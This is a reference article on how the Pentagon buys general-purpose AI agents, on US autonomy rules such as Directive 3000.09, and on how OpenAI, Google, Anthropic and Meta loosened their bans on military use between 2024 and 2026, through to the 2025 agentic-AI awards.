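# Military purchases of general-purpose AI agents and AI developers' reversals on military use

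## General agents, narrow weapons and how the Pentagon buys software

A general-purpose AI agent is a system that plans and carries out many kinds of multi-step work with software tools, without a new instruction for each step. Between 2024 and 2026, the developers of the most capable AI models ("frontier developers"), including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, dropped or loosened their bans on military use. By July 2025, four of them held Pentagon awards to develop "agentic AI workflows", the contract term for chains of tasks that agents carry out with some human supervision. "The Pentagon" here means the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

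Public debate about military AI is mostly about weapons that choose their own targets. Agents for office and planning work are a different product and fall under different rules, and they matter more to anyone who hopes to limit general agents.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It writes a continuation and then stops. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a second program that gives it a goal, a list of tools (such as web search, a file store, a database or a calendar) and a format for calling them. The model writes a plan and a call to one tool. The second program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next step, revising the plan if needed. This loop of planning, tool use and checking repeats until the result meets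 the goal, the agent reaches a limit on time or money, or it passes a question back to a person.

A user whose dentist's appointment clashes with a work trip types one sentence asking an agent for a new date. The agent reads the calendar, opens the clinic's booking page, finds two free slots and submits the form for the earlier one. The page returns an error because somebody else has just taken that slot. The agent books the other one, reads the confirmation and corrects the calendar. Nobody told it how to handle the error, and a fixed script would probably have stopped there.

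Staff work in a military headquarters often involves gathering information from several systems and revising a plan when problems appear. A logistics officer might need forty vehicles at a training area by Friday. An agent with the right access could search the maintenance database for vehicles fit to travel, look up fuel stocks and request a route. If a bridge on that route could not carry the heaviest trucks, the agent could request another route and recalculate the fuel. It could then draft the movement order for the officer to sign. This job involves no weapon, but a similar order in wartime would move people toward combat.

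In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot about military uses for language models and tried it on a few. Copilot then ran on a model with training data up to October 2023. It summarized a handbook and a mission report well. They concluded that a language model alone suited text analysis, question answering and drafting, but would need connections to other tools for logistics. Copilot's suggestions also changed from one day to another for no apparent reason, which is a problem for certifying such a system. The test is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which have the connections that Copilot lacked. The paper's list of staff tasks (operational reports, intelligence briefings, after-action reviews, logistics papers) still fairly describes the work available to them.

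A developer can put the same model inside a bounded tool, which does one kind of task with fixed inputs and outputs and has a person start or approve each use. For example, an officer pastes in a report, presses a button and receives a one-page summary. Whether a deployed system is general therefore depends on its tools, permissions and instructions as well as its model. Knowing which model the Pentagon has licensed is not enough to tell whether it has bought a general agent or a bounded tool.

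### A drone that homes on a target

Narrow weapon autonomy is software whose only function is to let a weapon or drone navigate, find targets or engage them. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio link and live video. Near the target, jamming or a hill may break the link, and the drone then drifts off or crashes. Homing software steers the drone over that last stretch. While the link still holds, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software then finds the same vehicle in each new camera frame and adjusts the motors to keep it in the center of the view until impact. It can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a memo or checking a fuel table, because it only turns camera frames into steering commands.

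Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS wrote in its paper *Defining Autonomy* that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, but that a typical strike by one first-person-view drone still takes three to six people. The paper is unclear about how far autonomy at the front goes beyond these aids. It says in one place that nobody has fielded full autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

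The distinction between general agents and narrow weapons would disappear if a frontier model controlled a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports no known public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude, Anthropic's model, or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon system. Secret programs could be using one this way.

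### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on weapon autonomy is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The homing drone is semi-autonomous, since the pilot marked the vehicle. If the pilot instead sent it to search a valley and hit any tank of a certain model, it would count as autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific group.

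Designers of both kinds must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not specify what level is appropriate. Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and another three-person approval before they enter service. Some systems are exempt from this review, chiefly supervised defenses that protect bases, crewed platforms and deployed drones by shooting at incoming equipment. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive prohibits no particular weapon and does not cover early laboratory work and field experiments, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

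The exclusions matter more for general agents. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, to unarmed platforms or to cyberspace capabilities, however autonomous they are. It therefore does not cover the agent that drafted the movement order, or one that compares contractors' bids or writes a campaign plan. More surprisingly, it also does not cover an agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network. The news outlet NOTUS went a little further in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it. That is right for staff software but too strong for weapons, because the directive requires realistic testing of weapons and applies the Pentagon's AI ethical principles to them.

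Software that recommends targets is near the boundary between semi-autonomous weapons and non-weapon systems. The semi-autonomous category includes weapon systems that cue and prioritize targets for an operator, but a planning program on a headquarters server, separate from any weapon, looks like a non-weapon system. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that commands munitions and can select and engage targets without an operator. They then describe this as covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, a much broader test that would probably include a good deal of intelligence analysis. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favors updating the definitions over replacing them.

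In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days from June 5, or until early September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. He also ordered a separate policy for AI in national security systems generally, so staff agents will have their own rules. A Senate panel made a similar distinction in its draft of the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would regulate autonomous weapons but largely supports wider use of generative AI and agents.

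### Four measures of generality

Vendors call so many products "agents" that the label helps little in deciding what an armed force has bought. The four measures below are this reference's own and don't come from an official standard. The last column describes a staff agent with few limits.

| Measure | Homing drone | Report summarizer | Staff agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | One | One | Many, including some that nobody listed in advance |
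| Access to tools and networks | Its own camera and motors | The text a user pastes in | Databases, email, file stores, other programs |
| Length of action without a person | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Hours or longer |
| Who starts the work | A pilot, for each strike | A user, for each document | A person, a schedule or another agent |

A system can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A program that watches a network for intruders may run for months without a person but do only one task. A chatbot will discuss nearly any subject, but without tools it can change nothing outside the conversation. A system is clearly a general agent when it combines wide range, wide access and long unsupervised runs. How long an agent runs unsupervised depends on its permissions as well as its ability. An agent that could work all day but needs a person's approval every ten minutes is,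 in practice, close to a bounded tool. Who starts the work matters because people can keep track of jobs they launched themselves much more easily than jobs that one program hands to another.

### Drexler's alternative to general agents

Some people want laws or treaties that limit the building or use of general agents. Part of their case rests on a proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that AI could match and surpass human ability in every area without anyone building a single agent that does everything. Instead, AI could consist of many services, each delivering one kind of result with limited resources and time, as a translation program does. Some services would design and test new ones, so the collection could grow to cover almost any task people want done without any part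 needing to pursue a broad, long-term goal.

For the forty vehicles, one service would list those fit to travel, another would compute routes and a third would draft the order. The officer would check each result before passing it on.

Supporters of restriction also argue that an agent with wide access, acting unsupervised for hours, has more chances to cause unintended harm and leaves people fewer chances to notice and stop it. If bounded services can do nearly all the useful work, they argue, the military would lose little by giving up general agents and would avoid much of that danger.

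The officer in the middle needs time to check every hand-off, so a customer in a hurry has a reason to automate the hand-offs. A chain of services that runs its own hand-offs, and can reorder the steps when something fails, starts to look like a general agent again. Drexler gave reasons to think that the world could do without general agents, but buyers may want them anyway. Armed forces are a hard test of the proposal because they value speed highly and because an agent restriction would need the consent of the governments that command them.

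### Prototype agreements, ceilings and network levels

Most custom Pentagon software programs follow the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of management rules with a planning phase followed by short cycles of building and release. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced two hypothetical programs, one AI and one conventional, through the planning documents that the rules require. The guidance covered modular delivery and cybersecurity well for both. It gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing a model's origins, when to retrain, and what to do when performance drifts. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps, but each program office had to interpret them for itself. Because the programs were hypothetical, the exercise shows gaps in the guidance rather than failures in the field. The gaps would still matter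 for agents, since a supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year.

The pathway governs how an office manages a program, and the type of contract is a separate choice. For the 2025 awards, the Pentagon chose prototype agreements, which the law calls "other transactions". These let it pay a company to develop and test something new outside most of the ordinary purchasing rules. The two sides can negotiate terms on intellectual property, data and payment that a standard contract would largely fix, which helps attract companies that do not normally sell to the military. If the Pentagon awarded the original agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can move to a production contract without another competition. A prototype agreement is therefore firm evidence only that the Pentagon wants to try a product, although it can lead to a much larger purchase. The Chief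 Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the 2025 awards. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

A contract ceiling is the most that an agreement can pay over its life. Each of the 2025 awards had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon did not promise any company that amount. It commits money in installments, called obligations, and pays it out later as the company does the work. An agreement can expire with most of its ceiling unused. Headlines usually give the ceiling, but the obligations and payments show how much the military has bought.

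Military networks have different security levels, and a product needs separate approval for each. The Pentagon rates cloud services by "impact level". Level 2 is for information cleared for the public, and Level 4 is for unclassified information that still needs protection, such as personnel records. Level 5 is for more sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. Top Secret systems run on their own networks. Secret and Top Secret networks have no ordinary connection to the public internet, so suppliers must arrange for their models to run inside them. An agent at Level 5 might handle budgets and personnel paperwork, while one at Level 6 could reach operational plans and intelligence reports. These approvals probably cause part of the delay between a model's public release and its arrival on military networks. In the White House memorandum, Trump gave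 agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that national security staff quickly get the most advanced models from more than one vendor.

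## How AI developers gave up their bans on military use

At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Meta, two of the leading developers, banned military use of their models outright. Google had a narrower pledge against weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and had said publicly that it would keep working with armed forces. Anthropic banned particular activities, such as designing weapons, but the bans it listed did not single out military customers. By February 2025, all four had loosened their restrictions. OpenAI and Google deleted text from their policies, while Anthropic and Meta kept their general rules and made exceptions for chosen governments.

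| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule | Flat ban on military use before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | From June 2018: no weapons or other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | From February 2025: no such list; a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | No |
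| OpenAI | Until January 10, 2024: no "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use of the service to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example | Yes |
| Anthropic | No design or use of weapons, censorship, disinformation campaigns or malicious cyber operations | From June 2024: the same bans, with contract exceptions that let selected agencies do foreign intelligence analysis | No |
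| Meta | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same words, with exceptions from November 2024 for US agencies and contractors and later for allies | Yes |

### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

Google's pledge came out of a staff protest. The company had supplied AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyze drone footage, and insisted that the work was not for offensive use. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on June 7, Pichai published a set of AI principles.

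Google listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It also said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how Google would be accountable for keeping to the principles.

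For technology other than weapons, the test in Google's 2018 pledge was whether it existed mainly to injure people. A general-purpose model does not, so an agent that drafts a movement order for forty vehicles would probably have passed, even in wartime. Google also promised to consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or building something custom for a customer, so it presumably objected less to selling the military a product it sold to everybody. The pledge would therefore have been only a slight obstacle to selling the military a general agent, though a serious one to selling it a homing drone.

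Google may once have had a stricter rule for DeepMind, the AI laboratory it bought in 2014. At the time of the purchase, Google reportedly committed never to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes (Hays, 2024, *The new 'land grab' for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI*).

### OpenAI's deletion of "military and warfare"

OpenAI's old policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave military use as an example. Within days of the policy change, the news outlet The Intercept noticed that the new page no longer mentioned the military. In its article *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix described the rewrite as an attempt at universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. Felix said that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the technology to develop or use weapons,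 injure others or destroy property, but declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

In a second message, Felix said more directly that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix said the new text gave OpenAI "the ability to have these discussions". The old ban had evidently hindered work that OpenAI wanted to do.

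Some later accounts overstated the change. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had erased its prohibition on weapons development, although in January 2024 it had printed the company's assurance that the prohibition remained. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from November 20, still forbid developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones.

The critics The Intercept consulted were more concerned about uses that fall between weapons and office work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought a rule about weapons alone would still allow a model to support military operations, as long as it did not help develop a weapon in the narrow sense. She considered it disingenuous to separate weapons from operations in this way, because command systems are part of how a weapon works. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written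 with OpenAI researchers about military risks in 2022, said the new policy emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law over safety. Much of warfare is lawful, so a rule that follows the law permits it.

OpenAI's later documents support Suchman's reading. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it assessed each proposed national security use through a formal internal process, and gave logistics, translation and summarization as examples of possible uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including national security, without human review. In July 2026, OpenAI published principles for national security work that do not categorically exclude offensive military operations. They allow some uses in targeting, with heightened scrutiny for systems that automate substantial parts of it. OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic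 surveillance, and it refuses to support decisions to use force without appropriate human judgment. That judgment can consist of deciding beforehand what type of target a system may engage, where, and for how long, and need not cover every action the system takes.

The November 2026 policy adds these principles to OpenAI's public rules. Nobody may use the company's services for national security purposes without its approval, and approved partners can get case-by-case exceptions to other restrictions. A soldier therefore may not plan a patrol with ChatGPT on a personal phone without that approval, though a contract may allow the military to use it for such work.

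### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta

From the start, Anthropic made exceptions through contracts. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from June 2024, announced exceptions allowing "carefully selected government agencies" to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. The examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The exceptions applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's AI risk scale.

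Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company considers before it changes the terms for an agency: how well the models suit the task, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking with Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. The page also lists domestic surveillance among the uses that remain forbidden. Anthropic did not say on either page whether an officer could use Claude to plan an operation, which is neither intelligence analysis nor weapons design. Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon over the limits on Claude became public in 2026.

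Meta began with the broadest ban of the four. Its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited military uses, espionage and anything subject to the US arms-export regulations. But anyone can download Llama models and run them on their own machines, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that Meta cannot then see the inputs or outputs. The ban therefore worked only on users who chose to respect it. It could deter Lockheed Martin, which had legal and reputational reasons to comply, but it could do little to stop a military laboratory abroad.

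In November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama (Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). Meta extended the offer later that year to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*).

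Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) still contains the ban in the same words, but the company considers requests from government agencies for prohibited uses case by case. An article carried by Startup Daily said that the November decision appeared to contravene Meta's policy. It was probably not a breach, because a company can waive its own license terms, but someone who reads only the policy would get a false idea of who uses Llama. Clegg did not name any military use that was still prohibited. He wrote that countries using AI for national security have a responsibility to do so ethically and in line with international law, which leaves the customer to decide the limits.

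### Google's removal of its pledge

In February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue from its AI principles. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, explained the decision in a company post, *Responsible AI*. *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025) quotes the replacement, a commitment to oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

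Google partly kept two of its four old exclusions. It retained international law as a standard and turned the rule on overall harm into a general promise to check whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. It dropped the two specific exclusions, for weapons and surveillance, without replacing them. Manyika and Hassabis kept the question of whether a project needs custom research or relies on general-purpose, widely available technology. A year later, Google (2026) still described the revised principles as the guide to its work.

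Google's decision to drop its pledge changed little for staff agents, which the pledge had hardly restricted. It mattered more for software that recommends targets, because Google would previously have had to argue about whether such a product directly facilitated injury.

### What each partnership supplied

Policy changes made sales possible, but most of the early sales went through defense contractors, which already had staff with security clearances, approved networks and customers. OpenAI's models were the first to be offered this way. In August 2024, Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's software, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, agreed to bundle their AI services for the US military and intelligence agencies, in an arrangement that covered classified environments. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft contributed GPT-4 and other OpenAI models, and Palantir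 contributed tools for targeting, analyzing data and proposing actions.

Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced a similar deal in November 2024. According to Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, defense and intelligence agencies could now use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI platform, on a system approved for information up to Secret. The companies said the models could process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and help officials make decisions in urgent situations, while officials kept their decision-making authority. The deal gave agencies general access to the models, as the release did not tie them to one mission or type of data.

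Palantir's offer of Claude to the government was also close to a sale of agents. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said an American insurer had automated much of its underwriting with 78 AI agents built on Palantir's platform and Claude, cutting a two-week process to three hours, and that the government would get the same advantage. This example comes from a sales announcement and concerns an insurer, so it is poor evidence of what any military office did in 2024, but it does show what Palantir thought it was selling. When Anthropic received its Pentagon award in July 2025, it said that Claude was already part of mission workflows on classified networks through Palantir, and that national security agencies were using versions of the model custom-built for them.

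OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, a defense technology company, had a much narrower purpose. The companies planned to improve systems that detect, assess and respond to attacks by drones and other aircraft. According to the announcement of December 4, 2024, published in full in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), Anduril would supply its library of data on drone threats and operations, and the companies would train OpenAI's models on it. The models would quickly combine urgent data and reduce the load on human operators. By the measures used for the homing drone and the staff agent, the trained models have a narrow range of tasks and a short time for each action, even though they started as general models.

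Neither company explained in the announcement how the work fitted OpenAI's continuing ban on developing or using weapons. In most cases it probably fitted because shooting down an unmanned drone injures nobody, but the companies also mentioned threats from crewed aircraft. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described anti-drone systems as the "initial focus", so the work may not have been limited to them. A former Pentagon official told Hays that some technology companies try to stay out of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack, but that such concerns sometimes fade as the contracts grow.

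Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a model available only in controlled government environments. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) offered it for planning military or intelligence operations and understanding adversaries' vulnerabilities. A later product page, Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, adds "target analysis". These are all analysis and planning tasks, and neither source mentions a system that acts by itself for hours. Other contractors used Llama for smaller jobs. Oracle built on it to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin used it to write code and analyze data.

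By September 2025, Meta's own work with Anduril was on hardware: wearable devices meant to improve soldiers' perception and decision-making, using Meta's experience with augmented and virtual reality. Kaplan called the project the largest effort of its kind. The devices may contain a language model, but their purpose is to show soldiers useful information, so the project is weak evidence of demand for general agents.

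The products closest to combat were narrow, while the general-purpose products were for analysis and staff work. A policy that forbids weapons development applies much more easily to the narrow products than to the general-purpose ones.

### The companies' reasons and the dates

The public justifications became more alike over time. In October 2024, OpenAI wrote that "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development". Four months later, Manyika and Hassabis wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and listed nearly the same values. Clegg wanted American open-source models to "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere". OpenAI and Anduril called the race between the United States and China a reason to act at once.

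Rivalry with China was real, but it poorly explains when AI developers dropped their bans. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) traces official warnings about Chinese and Russian investment in AI back to the Pentagon's 2018 strategy. A national commission repeated the warning in 2021, yet OpenAI and Meta kept their bans, or wrote new ones, for years afterwards. Developers seem to have begun citing China only after the first policy changes. OpenAI's explanation in January 2024 did not mention China, and neither did Anthropic's in June, which was about the needs of public servants.

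Reuters's report that China had reworked Llama for military purposes may have hurried Meta's announcement that it would allow military use, but it almost certainly didn't cause the decision. The announcement came three days after the report, which makes Meta the best case for the argument that developers dropped their bans because the bans couldn't stop the Chinese military and handicapped only Americans. But US officials were already trying out Defense Llama on several classified networks, and Scale AI had worked on it over the previous year, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024). Unless Scale was breaking the license of a company that then named it as a partner, Meta had agreed to military use well before the Reuters report.

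A financial motive fits the timing of OpenAI's changes better. Hays described developers facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and growing pressure to show a return. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported on the company's sales effort on October 17, a week before OpenAI published its approach to national security. But the immediate sums were small. By Fortune's count, the Pentagon had paid AI companies close to $1 billion under official contracts in two years, and the recipients that Hays named were lesser-known contractors. Most of the military's work with generative AI still consisted of small projects and tests. A developer that changed its rules for revenue in 2024 was counting on much larger contracts later.

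Direct revenue also explains little of Meta's reversal, because Meta lets others download Llama for free. Fortune (2024) suggested a different commercial motive, the contest over whose models become the world's open-source standard. Clegg likewise wrote that military use would help establish American standards. Fortune added that Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

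AI companies were interested in Pentagon contracts before developers changed their policies. For a thesis finished in February 2023, Bowne surveyed decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them. The firms already saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and its contract rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Bowne recommended wider use of "other transactions", the contract type behind the 2025 awards. The sample included firms of every size, so the finding may not describe OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that AI companies in general avoided the Pentagon on principle until 2024.

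Competitors' moves could explain the later changes but not the first, because OpenAI had no rival's reversal to copy in January 2024. By February 2025, Google was the only one of the four companies without either an exception for national security customers or a rewritten rule, and one AI executive had told Hays that the rush was a "massive land grab". The sequence would look much the same whether the later companies were imitating their rivals or each company was answering the same customer's requests at its own speed.

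Most of these changes came before Donald Trump won the election of November 5, 2024, so his victory cannot explain them. OpenAI had deleted its ban ten months earlier, Anthropic had written its exceptions, and Meta had opened Llama to military use. In its October statement, OpenAI welcomed a memorandum on AI and national security that President Biden's White House had issued the same day. Only the Anduril deal and Google's revision clearly followed the election. Google's came about two weeks after the inauguration, so the new administration may well have influenced when, or how openly, the company acted.

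A gradual change in attitudes is harder to date. One investor told Hays that opinion began to turn about two years before, with an essay on "American Dynamism" in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz presented defense work as support for the national interest. The timing fits, but it would also fit almost any other influence from 2022 or 2023. Based on the dates alone, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI saw useful and eventually profitable government work that its ban prevented, and that the other developers had similar opportunities and less reason to hold back once a leading rival had dropped its ban. China and the change of government then made the decisions easier to defend.

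### What employees could change

In 2018, within about two months of the petition, Google's employees got the company to leave Project Maven and publish the pledge, which lasted a little under seven years. Their leverage came partly from the labor market, since Silicon Valley firms had avoided military work to recruit and keep left-leaning engineers.

Hays argued that the layoffs after the pandemic discouraged protest and gave employers more freedom to pursue military business. This is plausible, because resigning is a weaker threat when a company is already cutting jobs. But Hays gave no count of protests before and after the layoffs, and AI researchers with rare skills were in a stronger position than most of the people who lost their jobs.

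OpenAI involved its staff in drafting its 2026 principles for military work. It held listening sessions and brought in employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships, according to its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). It also hired David Kris, an outside national security expert, to help run the process and give an independent judgment. The principles did not ban offensive operations that stayed within the limits on surveillance and the use of force. OpenAI did not say what employees asked for or which parts of the text they changed.

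## What the Pentagon's contracts of 2025 and 2026 ask for

Most early military sales of frontier models went through contractors such as Palantir. In June and July 2025, the CDAO signed agreements directly with four developers. The public notices are only a few lines long, but contract papers released later, a purchasing strategy from January 2026 and a new round of agreements in May 2026 show much more of what the Pentagon wanted.

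### The four awards of 2025

OpenAI's award came first, on June 16. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes the work as prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for its own administration, such as payroll, purchasing and health care. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describes the awards to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC in almost the same words. AIQ Phase is almost certainly the company through which xAI took its award, because CDAO (2025) named xAI as a winner that day and no other company on the list could be xAI.

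At signing, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each company, or 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling. The four initial commitments came to just under $8 million. The total would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised all its options on all four agreements, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*.

Sources differ on how long the agreements run. The official lists estimate completion in July 2026, about a year after the awards. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, gives the same length for xAI's agreement (*HQ08832590015*) and Google's (*HQ08832590013*). OpenAI's agreement seems to have begun as a one-year deal. According to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the Pentagon later moved its end date from June 2026 to June 2027.

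That record also shows that by March 31, 2026, more than nine months into the agreement, the total commitment to OpenAI had grown by only one dollar, to $1,999,999. The Pentagon had by then expanded the agreement to cover its classified networks. The small increase doesn't prove that the Pentagon had lost interest. Public databases can be late or incomplete, they exclude classified budgets, and other offices may pay for the same models through other contracts.

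According to the CDAO's announcement, all four awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". The announcement didn't list the areas, but Doug Matty, then the head of the office, mentioned warfighting, intelligence, business and enterprise information systems, which together cover nearly all of the Pentagon's work. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*, a CDAO official said that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows to address our hardest challenges", and that access to the company's staff was critical for increasing both "Joint Force lethality" and administrative efficiency.

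OpenAI itself described milder uses, including helping service members and their families get health care, simplifying how officials look at purchasing data, and supporting cyber defense. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) presented Google's award as a way to speed up the use of AI and cloud services. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control* (2025) listed more warlike uses, including command and control, information operations and uncrewed systems. The list is weak evidence about these awards because the magazine gave no source for it and it resembles one the CDAO published in 2024 for a different program.

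An OpenAI spokesperson gave the most informative statement, telling DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined" but "could include all of our services". The spokesperson also said that OpenAI's ban on developing or using weapons still applied, and that the project could lead to a production agreement. HigherGov lists OpenAI's award as competitive, which is a requirement for moving directly to production.

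The Pentagon could already give its staff a chatbot without these awards. The CDAO said in the same announcement that it was already providing general-purpose models to several headquarters through an Army service and building models into its own data platforms. The awards added direct work with the developers on agents.

### Information in both directions

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of documents from the four deals. The Intercept had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents include the original agreements and later amendments, with many passages blacked out.

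Under the agreements, the companies build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Nearly any useful software would meet this description, including the agent that arranges forty vehicles, a program that summarizes reports, and one that recommends targets.

All four agreements have a section on sharing information, under which the companies provide access to their best language models and brief the Pentagon on how well the models perform, how other customers use them and what future models may be able to do. The companies also comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and Google's agreement has the company "inform" the CDAO's strategy. Companies that hope to sell AI to the Pentagon are therefore advising it on what to adopt. That may be hard to avoid, because a developer knows more about its next model than outsiders do, but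 its forecasts of what that model will do also serve to promote it.

In return, the companies may receive briefings on military missions and threats, the Pentagon's plans for AI, and benchmark datasets (test tasks with known good answers). The Pentagon could, for example, give a developer several hundred old supply requests and the decisions experienced officers made on them. The developer would run its newest model on the requests, study the mistakes, and adjust the model or its instructions. The military would get a better logistics agent as a result, and the developer would learn where its general model was weak.

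According to the contract language, the mission briefings are meant to "inform development / release of technologies", so military needs could influence what these companies build for everyone, or when they release it. The Intercept gives no example of this happening, and the wording allows the briefings but doesn't require a developer to act on them.

The Pentagon hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". A developer can refine a finished general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would fine-tune its prototypes on Pentagon data.

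Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the reference to autonomous systems undermines the companies' later claims to have firm limits on autonomous weapons. She described engineers working closely with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The published wording does not establish this. It mentions autonomous systems as an example of an area where better models might help, without specifying a product, and such a system can be a driverless supply truck or an unarmed drone. However, nothing in the quoted passage excludes weapons.

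### Forecasts, exercises and engineers

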